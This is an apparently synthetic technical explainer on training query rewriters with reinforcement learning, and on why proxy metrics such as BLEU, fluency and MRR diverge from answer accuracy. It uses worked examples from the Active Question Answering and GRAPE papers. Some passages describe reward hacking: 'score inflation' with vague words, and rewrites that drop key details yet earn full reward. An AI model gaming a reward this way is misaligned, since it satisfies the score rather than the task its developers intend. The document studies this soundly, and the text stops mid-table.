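# Proxy metrics versus end-task reward in reinforcement-learned rewriters: why BLEU, fluency and query quality can diverge from downstream accuracy

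## How a rewriter is trained, and what can be measured along the way

A rewriter is a language model that rewords a question, a search query or a prompt before passing it to another system, called the downstream system. The downstream system stays fixed, and may be a search engine, a question-answering model or a commercial language model that outsiders can only send text to. Rewriting helps when people's wording suits the downstream system poorly. For example, "When was it released?" makes sense in the middle of a conversation but is nearly useless as a search query. The language people write in also matters. *Rewrite What Matters* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model solved 87.2% of grade-school maths problems in English but 60.0% in Bengali. Adding a trained rewriter raised the Bengali figure to 74.4%.

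Early rewriters learned to imitate queries that people had reworded by hand. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that people write such rewrites to be readable, which does not necessarily make them good for retrieval. Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which the rewriter produces text, a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. An end-task reward scores the final result, such as whether the answer is correct. The customary measures, such as fluency and overlap with human rewrites, are proxies because they score something earlier or easier to measure than the final result. Rewriters trained on an end-task reward often produce text that scores worse on these proxies but leads to better answers. How far a developer can rely on a proxy depends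 on the measure and what it is used for.

### One question through the loop

*Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) describes an Active Question Answering agent whose rewriter was trained on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One clue reads "This 'Father of Our Country' didn't really chop down a cherry tree", and the answer is George Washington. The rewriter samples a rewrite of the clue token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the same clue can produce different rewrites. The downstream system, a question-answering model, receives the rewrite and selects its answer from the text of search-result snippets. A program then scores that answer against the reference answer, and training adjusts the rewriter's parameters to make high-scoring rewrites more probable. This cycle was repeated on other clues for 100,000 steps, each on a batch of 64.

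The answer is always compared with the reference answer to the original clue, so a rewrite that turns the clue into a different question, such as one about Abraham Lincoln, will usually produce a wrong answer and get no reward. But the score depends on the rewrite only through the answer, so broken grammar and repeated words don't lower it if the answer is still "George Washington". A rewrite could even contain the solution. Qi and colleagues, who reward only answer accuracy, guard against this by prompting the rewriter to keep all facts and numbers and not to solve the problem.

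Buck and colleagues kept the question-answering model fixed while training the rewriter, although they could have trained both. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) had less choice in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, because their downstream system was Bing search followed by ChatGPT. Freezing everything except the rewriter also makes the results easier to interpret. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues, for a search pipeline, that if only the rewriter can change, the reward measures the rewriter's causal effect.

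### Exact match and answer F1

Suppose the downstream system answers "George Washington president" and the reference is "George Washington". Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of predicted words that appear in the reference, here 2/3. Recall is the share of reference words that appear in the prediction, here 2/2 = 1. F1 is their harmonic mean:

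$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

Buck and colleagues used F1 as the reward and reported both.

### From the score to the update

Write $q_0$ for the original question, $q$ for a rewrite and $\pi_\theta(q \mid q_0)$ for the probability that the rewriter, with parameters $\theta$, produces $q$. (Papers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy.) Let $f(q)$ be the downstream system's answer and $R$ its score against the reference for $q_0$. Training tries to maximise the average score over the rewrites the model would produce:

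$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_0)}\big[R(f(q))\big]$$

Ordinary gradient training would have to pass through $f$, whose internals the rewriter cannot reach. The policy-gradient method needs only the score:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_0)}\big[(R(f(q)) - B(q_0))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid q_0)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid q_0)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $q$ more likely. The bracket in front sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. $B(q_0)$ is the baseline, the average score the rewriter currently gets on this question. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value. The difference between the score and the baseline is called the advantage.

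The reward is a single number for the whole rewrite, so in any one update a useless word in a successful rewrite gets as much credit as the words that made it succeed. The difference emerges only over many samples.

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ma and colleagues used, trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that network. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ outputs with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of output $i$ is

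$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Both methods also clip the update: they track the ratio between an output's probability now and its probability when the model sampled it, and they remove the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1.

Four rewrites of the cherry-tree clue might lead to the answers "George Washington", "George Washington president", "Abraham Lincoln" and "Thomas Jefferson". Their F1 scores are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.45, and their advantages are about +1.21, +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. Under exact match, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training therefore makes the rewrite that led to "George Washington president" more likely under F1 but less likely under exact match.

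If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the rewriter learns nothing from the clue. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that advantages are also distorted in the groups that do produce an update. Suppose a rewriter succeeds on a hard question 5% of the time. Any group of eight with at least one success has an average of at least 12.5%, so a success gets an advantage of at most 0.875 (before division by the standard deviation) instead of the true 0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives questions different weights depending on their difficulty, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025).

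These problems are part of why developers use proxy measures. When nearly every attempt earns a reward of zero, the reward carries little information, but a score taken earlier in the pipeline often still varies.

### The KL penalty

Many training set-ups subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(f(q))\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(q \mid q_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q \mid q_0)}\right]$$

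KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the rewriter and the reference model give every rewrite the same probability, and it grows as the rewriter gives more probability to text that the reference model would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. For rewriters, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. If that model learned from human text, the penalty mildly and indirectly rewards resembling human text, and this alone may keep a proxy such as fluency from falling.

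Papers differ on whether to include the KL penalty. Ma and colleagues include it. Buck and colleagues instead added a small bonus for entropy, the spread of the rewriter's output distribution, because training otherwise tended to collapse onto a single fixed strategy. Coelho and colleagues write their objective without a KL term, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DAPO, a GRPO variant that deliberately omits it.

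When training includes a divergence penalty, PPO implementations typically subtract it from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the training loss. Summing over every possible text is impossible, so programs estimate the divergence from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that the estimator common in GRPO gives a biased gradient of the intended penalty. Their training runs with it in the loss were still stable, but putting the same estimator in the reward led to collapse. Two experiments that report the same $\beta$ may therefore constrain their rewriters by different amounts.

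### Where on the path a measure sits

A developer can take a measurement at any point between the rewrite and the answer.

| What it scores | Examples | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a human text | BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping word sequences | Human-written references |
| The rewrite alone | Fluency score (how probable another language model finds the text); query clarity (how far the query's associated vocabulary stands out from the whole collection's) | A language model or statistics of the collection |
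| What the rewrite retrieves | Recall@k (whether the right document is among the first k); MRR (the average of 1 divided by its rank) | A search run and labelled documents |
| The final answer | Exact match, answer F1, accuracy | The full system and reference answers |

Whether a ranking score measures the end task or a proxy depends on the product. Coelho and colleagues build a search system, so the ranking of passages is their final result. In a pipeline that goes on to write an answer, the same score is a proxy.

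Rewards often combine scores measured at different points in the pipeline. Ma and colleagues add a term to EM and F1 that is +1 if the retrieved text contains the answer and −1 if it does not. In *MaFeRw*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine ROUGE against a human rewrite, similarity between the rewrite and the right document, a ranking score for the retrieved documents, and ROUGE between the generated answer and the reference. Running the full pipeline during training took them days, so they trained small models to predict the last three scores. Using those predictions as reward adds another layer of approximation between the rewriter and the answer.

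### The uses of a proxy measure

The same measure can do four different jobs, and an error in it has different consequences in each.

In a warm start, the rewriter learns from example texts before any reinforcement learning. Buck and colleagues trained theirs first on translation and then on about 1.5 million pairs of paraphrased questions, which in effect trained it to imitate human text. A warm start is often necessary. Coelho and colleagues report that without one, a small model mostly produced output in an invalid format, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. Ma and colleagues took their examples from a large language model rather than from people and kept only the rewrites that led to a correct answer, so their warm start already reflects the end task. A poor proxy at this stage gives the rewriter a poor starting point, which later training can correct.

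The most demanding use of a proxy metric is as the reward, because it then shapes every update. The rewriter will learn whatever raises the score, including behavior its designers never intended.

Using a proxy to choose a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, optimizes the proxy less strongly than training on it does, because the proxy only selects among versions that some other signal produced. Buck and colleagues monitored the answer reward of the single top-ranked rewrite on held-out questions. This differs slightly from the performance of their full system, which generates 20 rewrites and picks one answer. Results from Coelho and colleagues show that a measurement taken early in training can favor the design that ends up worse. On TopiOCQA, a conversational search benchmark, their multi-step rewriter had an MRR of 19.4 (out of 100) after the warm start, against 20.7 for a simpler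 single-step version. After reinforcement learning, the multi-step rewriter scored 41.4 and the single-step version 34.3.

A proxy used only for evaluation does not change the model, so the only harm it can do is mislead the people who read it. It can also save them a lot of money. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) reports that retrieval scores based on small units of information reliably predict the quality of generated answers, especially when retrieval and generation have the same aim. It also reports that complex or iterative pipelines can weaken this relationship.

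### Three kinds of divergence

"The proxy diverged from the reward" can describe three situations, and they call for different responses.

A proxy metric can fall while the reward rises. Between the warm start and the end of reinforcement learning, the BLEU score of Buck and colleagues' rewriter on a paraphrasing test fell from 11.4 to 8.6, while answer F1 from its top rewrite rose from 31.0 to 36.8. The rewriter was not trained on BLEU, so the drop did not harm its answers, but a developer who stopped training when BLEU fell would have lost the gain in F1.

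A proxy can also rise while the result stays flat, usually because the proxy is being used as the reward. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *GRAPE*, trained rewriters for image search and tried rewarding the similarity score between the rewritten query and the target image. The rewriter learned to add vague words such as "real-world" and "environment", which raised the query's similarity to the target but also to many irrelevant images, so the target gained little or nothing in the ranking. They call this score inflation. The training curve still looks good when this happens, so detecting it requires measuring the ranking separately.

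In the remaining case, which needs no training run, two measures rank finished systems differently. On QReCC, another conversational search benchmark, Coelho and colleagues list an earlier rewriter, CHIQ-Fusion, with a Recall@10 of 78.5 and an MRR of 54.3, and their own multi-step rewriter with a Recall@10 of 75.8 and an MRR of 57.2. CHIQ-Fusion gets the right passage into the first ten results more often, while the multi-step rewriter tends to place it nearer the top. Which is better depends on how many of those ten results the person or model reading them will use.

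## The Active Question Answering experiment: better answers from worse paraphrases

Buck and colleagues gave the clearest early evidence that a rewriter can learn to produce better answers even as its paraphrases get worse. The result may not apply to all rewriters, because some details of the experiment made the downstream system unusually tolerant of broken language.

### The clues and the question-answering model

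The *Jeopardy!* clues come from *SearchQA*, a dataset by Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017). They collected 140,461 clues with their answers, entered each clue into Google and stored the text snippets it returned, about 50 per clue. They kept only clues whose answer appeared in the snippets and was at most three words long. The average answer is 1.47 words.

A rewrite changes only the question that the downstream model uses to find an answer in the snippets. The snippets themselves stay the same, because Google found them using the original clue. They already contain a lot of information about the answer. Dunn and colleagues tried a method that ignores the clue and picks the most distinctive word in the snippets. On test clues with one-word answers, it was right 12.7% of the time, and the right word was among its top five 49.0% of the time. A few well-chosen words from the clue can therefore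 be enough. In one example from Buck and colleagues, the words "caine teamed freddy" led to the correct film, *Dirty Rotten Scoundrels*.

The downstream model was BiDAF, from *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016). It reads a question and a passage and picks the answer's first and last words. Buck and colleagues joined the top ten snippets to form the passage. For 10% of clues, the answer isn't in those snippets, and they counted all of these clues as failures.

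Before the clues reached the rewriter, preprocessing had put them in lower case and deleted common words such as "the" and "by". Buck and colleagues trained BiDAF on clues in this form. Its "unaltered question" is therefore a string of keywords, and a fluent English question is in a style absent from its training data.

### From translation to paraphrase to reward

Large collections of English paraphrases were scarce, so Buck and colleagues built their rewriter from a translation model. They trained it on United Nations documents in six languages, which gave 340 million training examples across 30 language pairs. They then used it to translate from English into English, a pair not in the training data. The results were poor. For example, the model rewrote "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?" as "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?"

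They then continued training on Paralex, a database of paraphrased questions. Much of it was noisy, so they kept only pairs in which the two questions shared more than half of their combined vocabulary. The model now rewrote the Super Bowl question as "What year did superbowl take place?", which is readable but no longer asks for the month or day. Buck and colleagues called this version Base-NMT (neural machine translation) and used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

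The reward was the F1 score of BiDAF's answer. Before Buck and colleagues added an entropy bonus, the rewriter often collapsed to a poor deterministic policy, producing the same rewrite every time it saw a given question. Such a policy is hard to escape because identical rewrites all get an advantage of zero.

### BLEU and answer quality for four rewriters

To measure paraphrase quality, Buck and colleagues used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. They gave the rewriter one caption and used BLEU to score its output against the other four. They tested Base-NMT, the version after reinforcement learning, a version trained without the Paralex data, and a version with extra training on duplicate questions from the website Quora.

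| Rewriter | BLEU on captions | Answer F1 on test clues, top rewrite only |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered clue) | – | 34.6 |
| Translation data only, no Paralex | 5.0 | At least 5 points below Base-NMT |
| Base-NMT | 11.4 | 31.0 |
| Base-NMT plus Quora data | 11.6 | No significant change from Base-NMT |
| Base-NMT plus reinforcement learning | 8.6 | 36.8 |

BLEU and F1 moved together across the three rewriters that learned only from human text. Leaving out Paralex lowered BLEU by 6.4 points and F1 by at least 5 points. Adding Quora raised BLEU by only 0.2 and changed the question-answering scores little, with none rising by more than half a point. A developer who had seen only these three rewriters would reasonably have concluded that BLEU was a usable guide to F1.

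The rewriter trained on answers breaks the pattern. It has the second-lowest BLEU but the highest F1, which is 5.8 points above that of the model it started from.

Base-NMT also did worse than no rewriter at all, by 3.6 points. Its rewrites were more readable than the stripped clues, but they dropped words that BiDAF needed. Current language models can do similar damage. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested a model that was prompted, but not trained, to rewrite 648 financial questions for a search engine that matches texts by meaning. The rewrites worsened the ranking of the right documents for 34.7% of the questions and improved it for 18.8%. In the worst cases, the model had swapped financial jargon for near-synonyms, or turned informal wording that matched the documents into formal wording that didn't. But it had also replaced words in 95.9% of the questions that improved, so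 replacing words is not harmful in itself.

### How the language changed

One clue is "Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote 'War and Peace'", and its answer is Leo Tolstoy. The table shows each version of this clue, with averages for all the clues in the validation set. The last column is the average number of times a word occurs within one question, so 1.0 means no repetition.

| Version | The Gandhi clue | Average length in words | Average uses of each word |
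|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped clue | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace | 9.6 | 1.03 |
| Base-NMT | Who influenced count wrote war? | 6.3 | 1.01 |
| After reinforcement learning | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? | 11.9 | 1.2 |

The Base-NMT version looks most like a question, but it seems to be about who influenced the count, whereas the clue is about the count who influenced Gandhi. It also drops "gandhi" and "peace", two of the most useful words for finding Tolstoy.

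The version after reinforcement learning isn't a sentence. It drops "count" and "war", repeats "gandhi" and "peace", and shortens "influenced" to "influence". Buck and colleagues don't report BiDAF's answers to any of the three versions, so the example shows how the language changed but not whether accuracy improved.

They also checked fluency with a separate language model. It gave the Base-NMT rewrites a 50% higher likelihood than the stripped clues, and the rewrites after reinforcement learning a lower likelihood than either. The distributions overlap heavily, but the differences in their averages are statistically significant. The keyword-like input alone can't explain the odd language, because Base-NMT turned the same input into fluent questions.

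Also, the share of questions containing two or more words with the same stem, such as "influence" and "influenced", was twice as high in the final rewrites as in the stripped clues. The rewriter sometimes invented words, such as "densey" from "dense".

After reinforcement learning, 99.8% of the top rewrites began with "What is name", a phrase that opened only nine of the Base-NMT rewrites and none of the original clues. Buck and colleagues speculate that the phrase is connected to the answers, nearly all of which are names of some kind. But it could persist without helping. Once almost every sampled rewrite starts with the phrase, comparing their rewards no longer reveals whether it is useful. A phrase that helped a little early in training, or that happened to occur in some successful rewrites, could become fixed this way.

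### Why repetition can help BiDAF

BiDAF compares every word in the snippets with every word in the question. Write $S_{tj}$ for the similarity between snippet word $t$ and question word $j$. For each snippet word, BiDAF turns these similarities into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(S_{tj})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(S_{tj'})}$$

It then uses the weights to build a blended summary of the question, $\sum_j a_{tj} U_j$, where $U_j$ is the vector that represents question word $j$. If a word occurs $k$ times with the same similarity $s$ each time, its combined weight is

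$$\frac{k\,e^{s}}{k\,e^{s} + Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total of $\exp(S_{tj})$ over the other question words. This grows with $k$. Suppose all seven words of the stripped Gandhi clue are equally similar to some snippet word. Each gets a weight of 1/7, or about 14%. Adding a second "peace" raises the weight of "peace" to 2/8, or 25%, and lowers each of the others to 12.5%. The rewriter can't touch BiDAF's parameters, but by repeating a word it can turn up that word's influence.

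BiDAF also computes attention in the other direction, weighting each snippet word by its highest similarity to any question word. Adding a variant of a question word can change this maximum, while repeating the exact word doesn't. If a snippet contains "influence", a question containing both "influenced" and "influence" has two chances of a close match.

This arithmetic is approximate because BiDAF adjusts each question word's vector according to its neighbours, so two copies of a word aren't quite identical, and an extra word slightly changes the rest. But both directions of attention matter to the model. When Seo and colleagues removed the first, in which repeating a word has an effect, F1 on a different reading test fell from 77.3 to 67.7. Removing the second instead lowered it to 73.7.

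Invented words such as "densey" can work because BiDAF represents each word partly by its spelling. A network computes a vector from the word's characters, so "densey" can still resemble "dense" even though no dictionary of word vectors contains it. A system that relied on whole words alone could not connect the two.

### The comparison with classical search

Buck and colleagues compare these habits with two old techniques from search engines. The first is tf-idf weighting (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which scores a word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is elsewhere. A common form is

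$$w(t, d) = \text{tf}(t, d) \times \log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in text $d$, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number of texts that contain $t$. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word found in 10 of them gets a rarity factor of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, while a word found in 500 gets $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. Repeating a word raises the first part of the formula, and choosing rarer words raises the second. The final rewrites did both. Their words were more repetitive than those of the stripped clues and occurred in fewer of the snippet collections.

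The second technique is stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "influenced" in a query matches "influence" in a document. The rewriter achieved part of this effect by adding variants of words and using singular forms more often than plurals.

Programmers build these techniques into a search engine's matching formula. The rewriter could change only the text of the question, and it arrived at crude versions of the same techniques because they raised the reward. Buck and colleagues suspect from this that question-answering models like BiDAF worked mostly by matching patterns and ranking snippets, much as a search engine does, with little language understanding. That would explain why broken grammar did so little harm.

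The explanation is plausible but untested. Buck and colleagues did not remove the repeated words from the finished rewrites and score the answers again, which would have shown directly how much repetition contributes. Rarity alone can't account for the gain, because the Base-NMT rewrites also used rarer words than the stripped clues but produced worse answers. It probably matters which rare words survive. "Gandhi" helps to identify Tolstoy in a way that a rare word from a United Nations document would not.

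### Answers that stop in the right place

The printed examples suggest another source of improvement, one that has little to do with finding the right snippet. Buck and colleagues list BiDAF's answers to several versions of seven clues. The top rewrite after reinforcement learning gets a better answer than the stripped clue on two of the seven and does equally well on the other five.

One of the two asks which state contains the Cleveland Peninsula. Given the stripped clue, "cleveland peninsula 40 miles northwest ketchikan state", BiDAF returned a passage of more than a hundred words that began with the correct answer, "alaska". The extra words reduced precision to below 0.01 and F1 to 0.02. Given the new rewrite, "What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state state?", BiDAF answered "alaska", for an F1 of 1.

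The other clue lists three characters played by Julia Roberts. BiDAF's answer to the stripped clue again began with the right name but included many extra words, and it scored 0.04. Its answer to the new rewrite was only "julia roberts".

In both cases BiDAF had already located the answer, and the rewrite made it end the answer span earlier. Phrases such as "What is name" and "state state state" may signal that the answer is short. Seven hand-picked examples can't show how common this is. If it is common, part of the gain in F1 comes from trimming extra words from answers BiDAF could already find, which raises both F1 and exact match substantially.

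A rewrite can also produce the correct answer after dropping the detail that the question depends on. One clue asks about the number 12 jersey that the Utah Jazz basketball team retired. BiDAF wrongly answered "karl malone" to the stripped clue. One of the later rewrites, "What is name is name where utah jazz is retired jersey jersey?", produced the right answer, "john stockton". But that rewrite no longer contains the number 12, the one detail that separates Stockton from other Jazz players whose jerseys were retired. A reward based on the answer gives such a rewrite the full reward.

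### Rewriting versus choosing

The figure of 36.8 is for one rewrite per clue. In the full system, a selector picks among BiDAF's answers to 20 rewrites. The selector is a second network, trained to tell better-than-average answers from worse ones, and it raises test F1 to 45.6.

The paper's text gives the full system's gain over BiDAF as 11.4 points of F1, but the test scores in its results table differ by 11.0. The paper also reports a 32% relative improvement, which fits the smaller number.

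Most of those 11 points don't depend on reinforcement learning.

| | Top rewrite only | Selector choosing among 20 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning (Base-NMT) | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

Adding the selector to Base-NMT brings F1 to 42.9, which is 8.3 points above the unaltered clue. Reinforcement learning adds another 2.7 points. Without the selector, reinforcement learning adds 5.8 points, but the rewriter still scores only 2.2 points above the unaltered clue.

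So the fluent Base-NMT rewrites made BiDAF's answers worse when it used only one of them, but much better when a selector could choose from a pool. Twenty questions give BiDAF twenty chances to produce the right answer. The selector can also choose the unaltered clue, as it did for at least three of the seven printed examples. The comparison with plain BiDAF is therefore between many attempts and one.

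Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018), two of whom had worked on the original system, examined the role of the pool in *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*. They trained ten rewriters on separate parts of the data and combined their answers, reaching a test F1 of 49.0 with BiDAF. The rewrites of each question overlapped far less than before, with a BLEU-based overlap score of 12.8, down from 45.7.

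A related experiment on document search suggests that using ten rewriters instead of one helped mainly because the rewrites were more varied. With the same kind of selector, 20 rewrites sampled from a single rewriter gave a ranking score of 21.5 on *Jeopardy!* questions, while one rewrite from each of ten rewriters gave 29.7. The average quality of the paraphrases therefore matters less to a system that chooses among rewrites than having at least one that works and a selector that can pick it out.

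### A different downstream system

Nogueira and colleagues also replaced BiDAF with BERT, a much stronger language model that Google released in 2018. BERT scored 69.1 on the test clues both alone and with the ten rewriters and a selector.

The rewrites may have been making up for weaknesses in BiDAF that BERT didn't share. But a selector that always chose the best available answer would have reached 75.4, so some rewrites led BERT to better answers. Nogueira and colleagues suspect that their selector lacked the information to pick those answers. They don't report BERT's score on single rewrites, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

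A rewriter trained on the final answer can produce text that helps more than one model. The multilingual rewriter that Qi and colleagues trained on answer accuracy alone also improved the results of five other models without further training. Some of these models came from different developers, and one was more than four times the size of the model used in training.

Qi and colleagues' rewriter had much less room to drift. It began as a capable general-purpose language model, a KL penalty kept it close to that model, and it had to choose from a fixed menu of operations, such as translating key terms or listing a problem's conditions separately. Buck and colleagues' rewriter had none of these constraints. Qi and colleagues don't test which of these differences accounts for the transfer, but their results suggest that the earlier rewriter's odd language came from its particular setup as well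 as its reward.

The original finding seems to hold in a second implementation. When Google released the system publicly, its engineers rebuilt the rewriter on newer translation software. The release announcement, *Open Sourcing Active Question Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Huebscher and Nogueira, 2018), describes the system's performance and behaviour as comparable to those in the paper.

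### How much the BLEU scores can support

The BLEU column was computed on captions of photographs, and the F1 column on quiz clues. Captions are statements, but the rewriters had learned from the Paralex data to produce questions. Base-NMT turned a caption about a man holding a tennis racket on a court into "how do you hold a tennis racket?" That output gets a lower BLEU score for being a question, even though the system was built to produce questions.

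Captions of one photograph are also weak paraphrases of each other, since two people may describe different things in it. In *Polly Want a Cracker*, Mao and Lee (2019) cite human ratings of how relevant paired sentences are to each other, which were 3.38 out of 5 for captions and 4.82 for Quora questions. They also tested a program that simply copies its input, and it got a BLEU of 19.0 on MSCOCO, well above all four of the rewriters that Buck and colleagues tested. The two papers may have computed BLEU slightly differently, but the gap is wide enough to show that a higher score on this test doesn't necessarily mean a better paraphraser.

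Part of the fall in BLEU from 11.4 to 8.6 may come from the rewriter's habitual opening, "what is name", which it also put in front of captions after reinforcement learning. Given a caption about a street light with a red arrow pointing left, it wrote "what is name a street light with red arrow pointing left?", while Base-NMT wrote "a street light with red arrow pointing?" Apart from the three opening words, the later version is more faithful to the caption. Since those words almost never occur in captions, they lower the score of every output they appear in. Buck and colleagues don't give a BLEU score with the opening removed.

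Four rewriters are also too few to establish whether a correlation exists. The paper doesn't compare BLEU and F1 question by question, so it can't show whether the less human-like rewrites were the ones that got better answers. It does show that one rewriter became substantially better at getting correct answers while its BLEU score and fluency both fell, so a drop in either measure is not sufficient evidence that a rewriter has got worse.

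Buck and colleagues conclude that paraphrase quality and fluency help up to a point, but are only partly aligned with getting good answers. The version without Paralex produced poor paraphrases and poor answers, which supports the first half of that conclusion. The Quora version shows that the benefit ends early. It had the best BLEU score of the four, but starting reinforcement learning from it instead of from Base-NMT led to identical final results.

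## Overlap with human text: BLEU and ROUGE

Buck and colleagues computed BLEU on photo captions. A fairer test compares each rewrite with a human rewrite of the same question, usually using BLEU or ROUGE.

### How the scores work

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, a program calculates the share of the candidate text's n-grams that also occur in a human-written reference:

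$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

The sums run over the different n-grams $g$ in the candidate. Taking the minimum, called clipping, prevents a text from scoring higher by repeating a matching word. Suppose the reference is the stripped Gandhi clue, "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace", and the candidate is "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Five of the candidate's nine words occur in the reference, but the second "gandhi" and the second "peace" are not counted. This makes $p_1$ 3/9, so the repetition that may have helped BiDAF lowers BLEU.

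BLEU combines the four precisions in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP):

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a candidate of two correct words would get a perfect score. BLEU-1 uses only $p_1$, while BLEU-4, the usual version, uses all four precisions. With several references, BLEU clips each n-gram's count at its highest count in any one of them.

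ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) comes from the evaluation of summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and shared word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $\ell$ words, precision, recall and their harmonic mean are

$$P = \frac{\ell}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{\ell}{r}, \qquad F = \frac{2\ell}{c+r}$$

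### Four versions of one question

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*, give an example from a conversation about the musician Aynsley Dunbar. The user asks "What happened after he was fired?", and the human rewrite is "What happened after Aynsley Dunbar was fired?" One of their rewriters produced exactly the same text. Another, trained on feedback from a question-answering model, added who fired him and when: "What happened after Aynsley Dunbar was fired by Herbie Herbert in late 1978?"

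The detailed rewrite has 13 words, and the reference has 7. All 7 reference words occur in the rewrite, so $p_1$ is 7/13. The rewrite also contains 6 matching pairs out of 12, 5 matching triples out of 11 and 4 matching runs of four out of 10. It is longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(\tfrac{7}{13} \times \tfrac{6}{12} \times \tfrac{5}{11} \times \tfrac{4}{10}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

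For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is the whole reference, so $F = 14/20 = 0.70$. The table also includes the user's original question and an invented rewrite about the wrong person.

| Version | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the human rewrite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detailed rewrite | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Original: "What happened after he was fired?" | 0.71 | 0 | 0.77 |
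| Wrong person: "What happened after Herbie Herbert was fired?" | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

The added details can help a model find the right sentence in a passage, but they nearly halve BLEU-1. The detailed rewrite scores lower on both BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L than the unchanged question or the one about the wrong man. BLEU-4 does better here because replacing or omitting "Aynsley Dunbar" leaves no matching run of four words, so the score is zero. But zero is too low for a question that shares five words with the reference. Researchers avoid these zeros by pooling the counts over a whole test set or adding a small smoothing term.

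### One rewriter, three rewards

Chen and colleagues tested whether a rewriter should learn to match human rewrites or to get good answers. They used CANARD, a dataset of conversational questions, each paired with a human rewrite that makes sense on its own. The downstream system was ALBERT, a language model they trained to extract answers from a passage. Its input was only the rewritten question and the passage, without the earlier conversation.

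The rewriter was BART-base, a fairly small language model. Chen and colleagues first trained it to imitate the human rewrites. They then continued with reinforcement learning in three separate versions, each with a different reward:

- ROUGE-L between the rewrite and the human rewrite.
- The F1 score of ALBERT's answer against the reference answer.
- ALBERT's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own best answer. This reward needs neither a human rewrite nor a reference answer.

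For each question, the rewriter produced one rewrite by sampling and another by always choosing the most probable next word. The second rewrite's score was the baseline, so training made the sampled rewrite more likely only if it scored higher.

| Rewriter | Answer F1 | Exact match | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
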